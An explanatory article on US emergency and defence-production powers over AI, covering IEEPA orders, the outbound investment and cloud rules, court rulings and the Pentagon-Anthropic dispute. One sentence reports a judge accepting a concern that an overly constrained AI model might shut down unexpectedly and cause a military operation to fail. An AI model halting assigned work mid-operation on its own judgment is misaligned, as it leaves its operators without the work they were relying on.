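# US presidential emergency powers over artificial intelligence

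## What a national emergency declaration does

A national emergency declaration activates powers that Congress has already given the president in other laws. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so nearly everything a declaration can do comes from those statutes. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of much of the US sanctions regime. It lets them block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. AI companies have many such dealings, including buying chips from factories abroad, renting computing power to foreign customers and taking foreign investment. A president who wanted to restrict any of these quickly would consider IEEPA early. For some purposes a declaration is unnecessary, because the Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act give the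 government power over AI companies and their products in ordinary times.

### The National Emergencies Act

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency but grants no emergency powers itself. Congress began work on it after Richard Nixon threatened in 1973 to pay for military operations in Cambodia under a forgotten Civil War-era law if Congress refused the money. A Senate committee then searched the federal code and found more than 470 emergency powers, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). Congressional investigators also discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congressional Research Service, 2024). The NEA ended the powers that rested on those old declarations.

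The rules for declaring a national emergency are in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The president declares the emergency, sends the declaration to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The administration can use emergency powers only after the president names the provisions of law it will act under, either in the declaration or in a later order. George W. Bush's proclamation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 listed sections of the code on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. Donald Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of March 2020 invoked a section of the Social Security Act, which let the health secretary waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules.

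After declaring an emergency, the president must keep an index of significant orders, send those orders to Congress and report on spending for each six-month period of the emergency. Under the U.S. Code, the emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation within the preceding 90 days. A president can also end an emergency by proclamation, as Joe Biden did with Trump's southern border emergency on 20 January 2021.

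The act does not define "emergency", and there is no settled count of the statutory provisions that a declaration makes available. Casey and colleagues put the number at 117 in January 2024. The most recent figure is 137, given in October 2025 in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* by Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center, a policy institute that keeps a running list. The provisions range from military deployment to farm exports and the dumping of garbage at sea, and most have no bearing on AI.

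### What IEEPA allows

To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, economy or foreign relations, and the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad. The law allows the president to use the powers only to deal with that threat and requires a new declaration for any new one. An emergency over electrical equipment, for example, could not support an order about AI models.

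Once the declaration is in place, the president may investigate, block, regulate, compel, void or prohibit almost any dealing in property, including its purchase, use, transfer, import and export. A separate clause covers foreign exchange, bank transfers with a foreign interest and the movement of currency and securities. The president may also require anyone to keep records of such dealings and hand them over under oath. A company that obeys an order in good faith is immune from lawsuits for doing so, which matters if it has to break a contract to comply.

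The foreign-interest requirement keeps IEEPA from being a general power over the economy. Its main clause covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". That requirement is easy to meet, and the person who receives the order can be wholly American, but a foreign party must be involved. The owner of a blocked asset also keeps title to it. The president may confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the country. President George W. Bush used that power in March 2003 to take over Iraqi state funds held in American banks.

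Congress also exempted four kinds of activity that the president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly". Three are personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, and transactions incident to travel. The fourth, the informational-materials exemption, protects the import and export of "any information or informational materials", commercial or not. Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to apply regardless of format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds but not software, though the list is expressly open-ended. The exemption does not protect exports that fall under the espionage laws or certain older export controls.

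Anyone who breaks an IEEPA order faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Treasury adjusts the fixed sum for inflation and raised it to $377,700 in January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*. Agencies kept their 2025 maximums for 2026 because a government shutdown left them without the price data needed to adjust them, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. The fixed sum is trivial for a large technology company, but a forbidden $100 million purchase would expose the buyer to a $200 million penalty. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

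### The bulk-power emergency of August 2026

A recent declaration shows how the two acts work together. On 26 August 2026 Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which was published in the Federal Register. The bulk-power system includes the country's generating facilities and high-voltage transmission network, but not the local lines that serve homes. Trump found, as IEEPA requires, that the foreign supply of equipment for this system was an unusual and extraordinary threat with its source substantially abroad. One reason the order gives is that the equipment might contain digital backdoors. It also lists the growth of data centres and artificial intelligence among the trends that have made the country more dependent on electricity and a successful attack more damaging.

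Trump invoked the NEA for the procedure, IEEPA for the power over transactions, and a section of title 3 of the US Code that lets presidents delegate their functions to officials. The order prohibits anyone under US jurisdiction from buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced grid equipment, but only if three conditions are met. A foreign country or national must have an interest in the property, and an interest in the supply contract is enough. The transaction must postdate the order. The Secretary of Energy must also have determined that the equipment, or a component or service that goes with it, comes from a supplier under the control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity", and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

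The order banned very little on the day Trump signed it. The law firm Steptoe told clients in *Executive Order 14420* (the Federal Register's copy is numbered 14421) that the order was not a categorical ban and that its reach would depend on the Energy Department. The energy secretary has 120 days, until 24 December 2026, to publish rules. Countries under a US arms embargo are covered from the start, and the secretary can add others by determining that their conduct is detrimental to national security or foreign policy. The secretary can also license individual deals, approve vendors in advance and negotiate safeguards as a condition of permission. The secretary therefore makes most of the decisions after the declaration, relying on the president's finding for legal authority.

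One provision may not satisfy the foreign-interest requirement. It lets the secretary order utilities to disconnect, replace or remove foreign-made equipment that they installed before the order. A Chinese manufacturer plainly has an interest in a pending sale, but it is much less clear that it still has one in a transformer that an American utility bought years ago, unless a service contract or software licence still connects the two.

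Under the NEA, each chamber of Congress should consider by 26 February 2027 whether to end this emergency, which will lapse on 26 August 2027 unless the president continues it.

### Why the checks are weak

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not override the executive in this way, and in 1985 Congress amended the NEA to require a joint resolution instead. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in effect if all 100 vote.

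In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border with money that Congress had declined to give him. The House voted against him 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36, according to the Cato Institute, but these majorities were 38 and seven votes short of the number needed to override his veto. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, which Biden opposed but did not veto. But that emergency was three years old and few people still wanted it, so its end is weak evidence of what Congress could do against a president determined to keep one.

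The routine checks have worked less well. The NEA requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" every six months, but Congress has almost never done so. The law does not specify how to calculate its deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*. Some experts cited by Casey and colleagues say annual renewal has become a formality. By January 2024, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still in effect. The oldest, declared in November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, was renewed in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

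Courts often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question outside their competence. In the litigation over its IEEPA tariffs, the Trump administration argued that judges could review the president's response to a threat but not whether the threat existed. An appeals judge asked in reply, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?" Judges are more willing to review whether a statute authorises a particular action. On that ground, the Supreme Court struck down Biden's student-loan cancellation and, in February 2026, the tariffs. But this kind of review depends on the statute containing limits, and Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 emergency provisions whose only meaningful condition is the declaration itself. He wants judges to examine emergency actions more closely when an administration has a record of bad faith, by ordering disclosure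 of evidence and testing whether the stated reason is the real one.

IEEPA has more enforceable limits than those provisions. Its threshold may prove as hard to enforce as the word "emergency", but the foreign-interest requirement and the exemptions are ordinary statutory limits that a company can ask a court to apply.

### Criticism, reform and the case for speed

Goitein objects that presidents have begun to use emergency declarations to get around Congress. She defines an emergency as a sudden and unexpected crisis that needs immediate action, and says emergency powers should last only until it passes or Congress has time to respond. Trump's border wall declaration did not meet that definition by his own account: "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Goitein faults Biden's student-loan plan as a similar move, but regards Trump's second term, with nine declarations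 in eight months, as a break with earlier practice. Between 1981 and the start of that term, the average was about seven every four years, according to an analysis published in The Spokesman-Review. She worries even more about presidents claiming powers that no statute grants, such as Trump's suggestion that an emergency declaration would let him keep control of the police in Washington, DC.

Her argument is weaker against the usual use of IEEPA. As she says, presidents have treated the act as a general sanctions power since 1977, and Congress has largely accepted this. The bulk-power order would fit her definition poorly, since Trump had declared an emergency over the same kind of equipment in May 2020, but it is ordinary for an IEEPA order.

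The leading reform, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would make emergency declarations expire by default. According to *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024), by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, a declaration would lapse after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it, and each further year would need another vote. The act's sponsors include the Republican senator Mike Lee and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes limiting any emergency to two years and repealing powers over matters that Congress could handle quickly enough itself.

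The argument for leaving presidents their discretion goes back to John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that legislatures are too large and too slow for a crisis, and that no law can foresee everything. Heritage concedes that after an event like the attacks of 2001, sometimes only the president can mobilize the country's resources fast enough. Some scholars add that IEEPA mostly carries out what Congress wants, and Congress has directed presidents many times to impose sanctions under it. But the need for speed only justifies discretion in the first days of a crisis. Congress can also act quickly, as when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and the ARTICLE ONE Act would leave the president's powers unchanged for the first 30 days. A better argument for discretion is that restrictions on foreign companies often have to last for years to have any effect, and a foreign government would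 have less reason to yield to them if they might expire at the next vote in Congress.

A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024. It reached the House floor that December, but the session ended without a vote. Any successor bill would need either the signature of the president whose powers it would cut or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Diamond considers a veto from Trump almost certain.

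## IEEPA orders that already reach AI

Presidents have applied IEEPA to several parts of the AI industry without declaring an emergency over AI itself. They relied on emergencies declared over cyberattacks, American investment in rival countries' technology, foreign equipment in US networks, and exports. Trump renewed all four in 2026. While these emergencies last, a president can issue new orders against the same threats without a new declaration. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks IEEPA third, behind the Defense Production Act and export controls, among the existing powers the government could use to oversee the most capable AI models.

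### Cloud computing

Barack Obama declared the cyber emergency on 1 April 2015 in Executive Order 13694, citing the growing number and severity of malicious cyber activities directed from abroad. The order let the Treasury freeze the assets of people responsible for serious attacks. It did not mention AI, and the connection came later, through cloud computing. Foreign hackers often rent servers from American companies, use them for an attack and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers, who might not know who their customers are.

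On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump signed Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules for companies that rent out servers. They would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records on them. Biden extended the plan to AI in October 2023 with two provisions of Order 14110, his main executive order on the technology. Section 4.2(c) called for cloud providers to report to Commerce whenever a foreign person used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) called for them to make their foreign resellers check identities too. (Order 14110 also made American developers report on their own models, but for that Biden used the Defense Production Act.)

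Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster in a single data centre. By a rough estimate, that much training would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months.

In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency...* (2024). Each provider would have to run an identification programme for foreign customers, though one that already followed good practice for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's deal could allow the training of a qualifying model, it would have to report at least the customer's identity and the training run's existence. The proposal would not require the customer to get permission to train the model. The Secretary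 of Commerce could also bar or restrict accounts, but only after finding that a foreign person had a pattern of using American servers for attacks, or that a foreign jurisdiction had many such people.

Commerce had asked for feedback on the customer checks in 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters argued that hackers could get around identity checks, and others that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The first objection is weaker for AI training than for hacking. A hacker may need only a few servers for a short time, while a provider could hardly overlook a customer who wanted tens of thousands of chips for months, though a shell company could still hide that customer's identity.

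The rule apparently never became final. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but Order 13984 remained in force. He renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026. The renewal notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked. Commerce is therefore still under a presidential instruction to make cloud providers identify foreign customers, and a short new order could bring back the training reports.

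### Investment in Chinese AI

Biden declared a separate emergency on 9 August 2023, in Order 14105, over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The order covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. It targets American money and the help that comes with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), the Treasury designed its programme for investments likely to convey both capital and "intangible benefits".

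The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, almost 17 months after Biden declared the emergency. It involves no case-by-case review, so American investors must work out for themselves whether the rule forbids a deal, requires them to notify the Treasury or leaves them alone. For AI, the answer depends largely on how much computing power the Chinese company used to train its model:

| Training or purpose of the AI system | Effect on the American investor |
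|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Forbidden |
| Exclusively or intentionally for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, at any size | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations, if no ban applies | Must notify the Treasury |
| Intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots, if no ban applies | Must notify the Treasury |

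The threshold for a ban is a tenth of the one in Order 14110, but important models could still fall below it. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If computing power were the only test, an American fund could have invested in the company as long as it notified the Treasury, although DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest Chinese models of its time.

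The rule also exempts publicly traded securities and some stakes in investment funds, including those of $2 million or less. But it bars Americans from knowingly directing a foreign fund into a deal they could not make themselves. If someone makes a forbidden investment, the Treasury can use IEEPA to void the deal or force the investor to sell.

Congress then put the programme into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The act adds the two tiers, prohibition and notification, to the Defense Production Act for seven years. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies. It also covers companies under the "direction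 or control" of certain Chinese entities or Communist Party members, even if they own less than half of the company. The Treasury will set the new technical thresholds.

According to Steptoe, the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new rules, and the existing ones stay in force until it does. Trump renewed the emergency for another year in August 2026, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries...* (2026). His notice describes the same threat as Biden's order and does not mention the COINS Act. Goitein thinks emergency powers should last only until Congress has had time to respond, and by that standard this emergency should already have ended. But ending it before the Treasury had finished its new rules might have exposed the old ones to a legal challenge.

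### Foreign technology in US networks

Trump declared the third emergency on 15 May 2019, in Order 13873. The threat was the unrestricted purchase and use of foreign information and communications technology, which a hostile government could exploit for sabotage or spying. The order works much like the bulk-power order of August 2026, except that Commerce makes the decisions and the order covers suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia.

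Commerce's first rules under the order, in January 2021, listed AI and machine learning among the technologies it could review. It has rarely used this power. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, which covers automated driving software from the 2027 model year and some hardware from 2030. Automated driving software is a form of AI, so the rule is IEEPA's most direct restriction so far on an AI product inside the United States.

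Trump renewed the emergency in May 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information...*, 2026). Of the four emergencies, it is the easiest to use against a Chinese AI service with American users, because the Commerce Department already has the rules and an office to apply them.

### Chips and the lapsed export statute

The United States restricts exports of AI chips through its ordinary export controls, but for many years those controls depended on IEEPA. They were originally based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repeatedly let expire. Ronald Reagan first used IEEPA to fill the gap in 1983, and the Brennan Center's list includes later emergencies of the same kind. The longest began on 17 August 2001, when George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13222, a few days before the act lapsed again.

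That emergency shows how weak the requirement of a foreign threat can be in practice. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024) describes the threat as "related to the expiration" of the act. Bush's order cited the danger of foreigners gaining unrestricted access to American goods and technology, but the immediate cause was that Congress had not renewed the act. The courts accepted this. In 2003, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, let Commerce keep export licence records secret under a confidentiality clause of the lapsed act, reasoning that Bush's order had kept the clause in force.

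Congress replaced the lapsed act in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which has no expiry date, and Commerce was able to rely on it when restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The 2001 emergency still continues because ECRA left in place a few older provisions on sanctions for export-control violations and weapons proliferation, which presidents carry out through IEEPA. Trump renewed the emergency in August 2026 (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, House of Representatives document, 2026).

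If ECRA were repealed or struck down, a president could keep chip controls going under IEEPA, which for 17 years supported a complete licensing system for goods, software and technology.

### The TikTok and WeChat rulings

Courts have been less accommodating when presidents used IEEPA against services that carry speech. On 6 August 2020 Trump signed orders against two Chinese apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat, under the network emergency he had declared the year before. He argued that the Chinese government could use the apps to collect Americans' data and to censor or spread information. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would forbid, including offering the apps in American app stores and hosting their data. Three federal judges blocked the bans before the main restrictions took effect.

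Two of the judges relied on IEEPA's exemptions. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, DC, blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads in September 2020 and the remaining restrictions in December. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions in a case brought by three people who made a living from TikTok videos. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos themselves. But IEEPA forbids the president to regulate informational materials even "indirectly", and both judges found that the restrictions would do so by stopping Americans from exchanging videos on the app.

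Nichols also relied on the exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The government argued that users' posts were valuable to TikTok. Nichols rejected this argument because any company that carries messages benefits from doing so, which would leave the exemption with almost nothing to protect. In December he added that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider obvious alternatives to a ban.

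Judge Laurel Beeler in California based the WeChat ruling on the First Amendment, finding that users had raised serious questions about whether the ban violated their freedom of speech. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, and the government had offered little evidence that a complete ban would address its security concerns. She noted that the government could have taken narrower steps, such as keeping WeChat off its own devices.

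All three judges issued preliminary injunctions, and Biden revoked Trump's orders in June 2021 before any appeals court had decided the main questions. The rulings therefore bind no other court. A president cannot overcome IEEPA's exemptions by producing better evidence of a threat, but Congress can pass a separate law that is not subject to them. In 2024 it passed one requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law against a First Amendment challenge.

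The same exemptions would make it hard to use IEEPA to ban a Chinese chatbot. A chatbot's answers consist of text and images, much like the publications and photographs that the statute lists as informational materials. The exemption for personal communications fits less well, because the user is writing to a computer program, not a person. Most restrictions on chips, investment and server rental are safer from this kind of challenge because they regulate equipment, money and services rather than communication.

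### The tariff ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had used the act to impose tariffs over drug trafficking and trade deficits, including duties of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners.

To defend the tariffs, the government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, from investigating a transaction to prohibiting it, and none of them raises revenue. The government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The same phrase in IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's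 reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. In almost 50 years, no previous president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs.

The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, the rule that a president or agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to use powers of great economic or political significance. Roberts applied it, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws, reasoning that emergencies are an easy pretext for taking power from Congress. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case without the doctrine. Kagan counted 99 combinations of IEEPA's verbs and the kinds of transaction they apply to, and observed that the 98 not in dispute had nothing to do with raising money.

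In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes. He found it odd that a president could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them.

Kavanaugh's complaint shows how much of IEEPA the ruling left intact. The majority said the act allows the president, for example, to block imports and prohibit transactions, citing past orders against Sierra Leonean diamonds and people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kagan added quotas and quarantines. The Court declined to define the full reach of the power over imports, but a ban on foreign AI hardware or on investment in Chinese AI companies looks much more like these examples than like a tax. Such orders also have the long record that the tariffs lacked, including the 17 years of export controls.

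A company that challenged a sweeping IEEPA order on AI would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, but it could not count on a majority for it. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to make a foreign-affairs exception to the doctrine, but they were ruling only on tariffs and set aside "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The three dissenters would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs at all, and Kagan and the justices who joined her did not use it. The company might do better with Kagan's method, which is to consider whether Congress has ever granted such a power or would be likely to. A ban on selling chips to a rival country would easily pass that test, but an order that used a small foreign shareholding as a reason to control an American company's research would be less likely to pass.

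Under the ruling, a president can still use IEEPA to forbid a foreign customer from renting American computing power, or to allow it on conditions, but probably cannot charge the customer a percentage of the price for permission. For chip exports, the Constitution's ban on export taxes would be another obstacle to such a charge.

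## Powers used on AI companies without a declaration

The federal government's strongest measures against developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have not depended on a declared emergency. Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make developers report on their models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same act to make Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supply its technology on the military's terms. In June the Commerce Department required an export licence for Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours the company withdrew them from all users worldwide.

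### The Defense Production Act

Harry Truman signed the DPA in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War. The act had seven titles, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that let the government requisition property and control prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Title I contains the Defense Production Act's main powers to compel companies. The president can make a company accept a government contract and complete it before its other orders, as Trump did in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories, but has barely used it since.

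Title III lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy their products. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, two of which matter for AI. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI developers could use such an agreement to share safety research, or even to pause or slow the growth of their training runs.

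The president can use any of these powers without declaring an emergency, but must connect the action to "national defense". Congress has widened the definition of that term several times. In 1950 it meant military and atomic energy operations, but it now also includes energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of physical and "cyber-based" critical infrastructure.

In theory, Title I could support a partial licensing system for AI. The Institute describes how the government might allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous models. It considers this unlikely and unprecedented. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its power over contracts to increase production, not to limit it.

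### The reporting duty in Order 14110

Biden used the DPA more mildly in Order 14110. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The companies had to report on their training runs and how they protected them, who held the model weights and how they secured them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. By late January 2024, Commerce was requiring these reports without having published a rule.

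The order did not name a section of the DPA, but its wording and Commerce's later statements point to section 705. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the order applied the act too broadly. The act's declaration of policy, its structure and most of its history concern the supply of goods needed for national defence, such as weapons, fuel or vaccines. Biden's order was not meant to increase the supply of anything. Mehra also objects that it addressed dangers that had not yet appeared and problems, such as job losses, with no direct connection to national security.

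The Institute calls the public objections to the order, including the claim that the DPA is about production and not restriction, "legally dubious". The text of section 705 favors the Institute's view. The section covers studies of what American industry can do as well as the enforcement of production orders, and a government inquiry into how capable and secure the leading models are resembles such a study. Mehra's examples of unrelated aims come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, not from its reporting section.

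Mehra's position fits past practice better. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and its last survey of the AI sector was in 1994. A duty to keep reporting indefinitely was new, and the Institute itself says that such an aggressive peacetime use raises concerns about executive overreach. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could impose a similar duty as long as the DPA is in force.

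### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Hegseth warned that the government could use the DPA to compel the company if it refused.

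In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued the next day that the strength of this threat depended on exactly what the government demanded. The government could easily justify demanding priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sold it, because agencies regularly use Title I this way, including for software. But the Pentagon was objecting to the restrictions, not seeking priority access.

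A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions would be more contentious. The government could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale, not the model, and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sold nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government was demanding a new product. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

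The government would have the most trouble if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly require companies to make things they do not normally supply. Government lawyers could point to the DPA's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's choices about how its model behaves count as expression, which courts have not settled.

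Rozenshtein expects the major questions doctrine to work against the more ambitious demands, and cites the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. Only three justices relied on the doctrine in that ruling, so it supports him less than he suggests. He also argues, more practically, that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone made the company give in.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two other laws instead of using the DPA. Rozenshtein had already observed that it is hard to call a company's technology both a risk to the military and so essential that the government must compel access to it. The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 led to an order on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.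 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump also imposed a government-wide ban on Anthropic, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Two courts have since disagreed about the government's motives. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the other law and blocked both wider bans, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision, according to Reuters' *US appeals court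 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Under these rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including any that contractors build or run for it, but the bans covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business remain blocked. Neither ruling decides whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

### The DPA's expiry date

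The DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and in December Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap spending act. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

If Congress does not renew the Defense Production Act in time, Title I and section 705 will lapse, although a few other provisions are permanent. Agencies could not then issue new priority contracts, but companies would still have to carry out existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

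The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the DPA to September 2031 but limit its Title I priority powers to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that this could restrict the president, who can now use Title I whenever he considers it necessary for national defense. The restriction would be weak because presidents can easily declare a national emergency. Under the bill, a defense secretary who wanted to repeat Hegseth's threat would first need the president to sign a declaration. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

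### Voluntary review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that invoked no statute. It set up a voluntary framework in response to the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Under the order, the National Security Agency assesses a model's cyber capabilities through a classified process and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer is expected to give the government access 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

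In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath objects that the order never defines "trusted partner" or specifies when everyone else will get access, so a developer and the government could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. Heath uses "Chokepoint State" to mean a way of governing in which officials control access to something valuable, such as chips, federal money or a new model, and use that control to reward allies and punish enemies. Large AI companies might welcome the arrangement, because they would help write the rules and could use the government's approval to hold off smaller competitors.

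Heath concedes that the order might have no effect, and contrasts it with export controls, which the government can enforce with civil and criminal penalties. The Commerce Department used export controls ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

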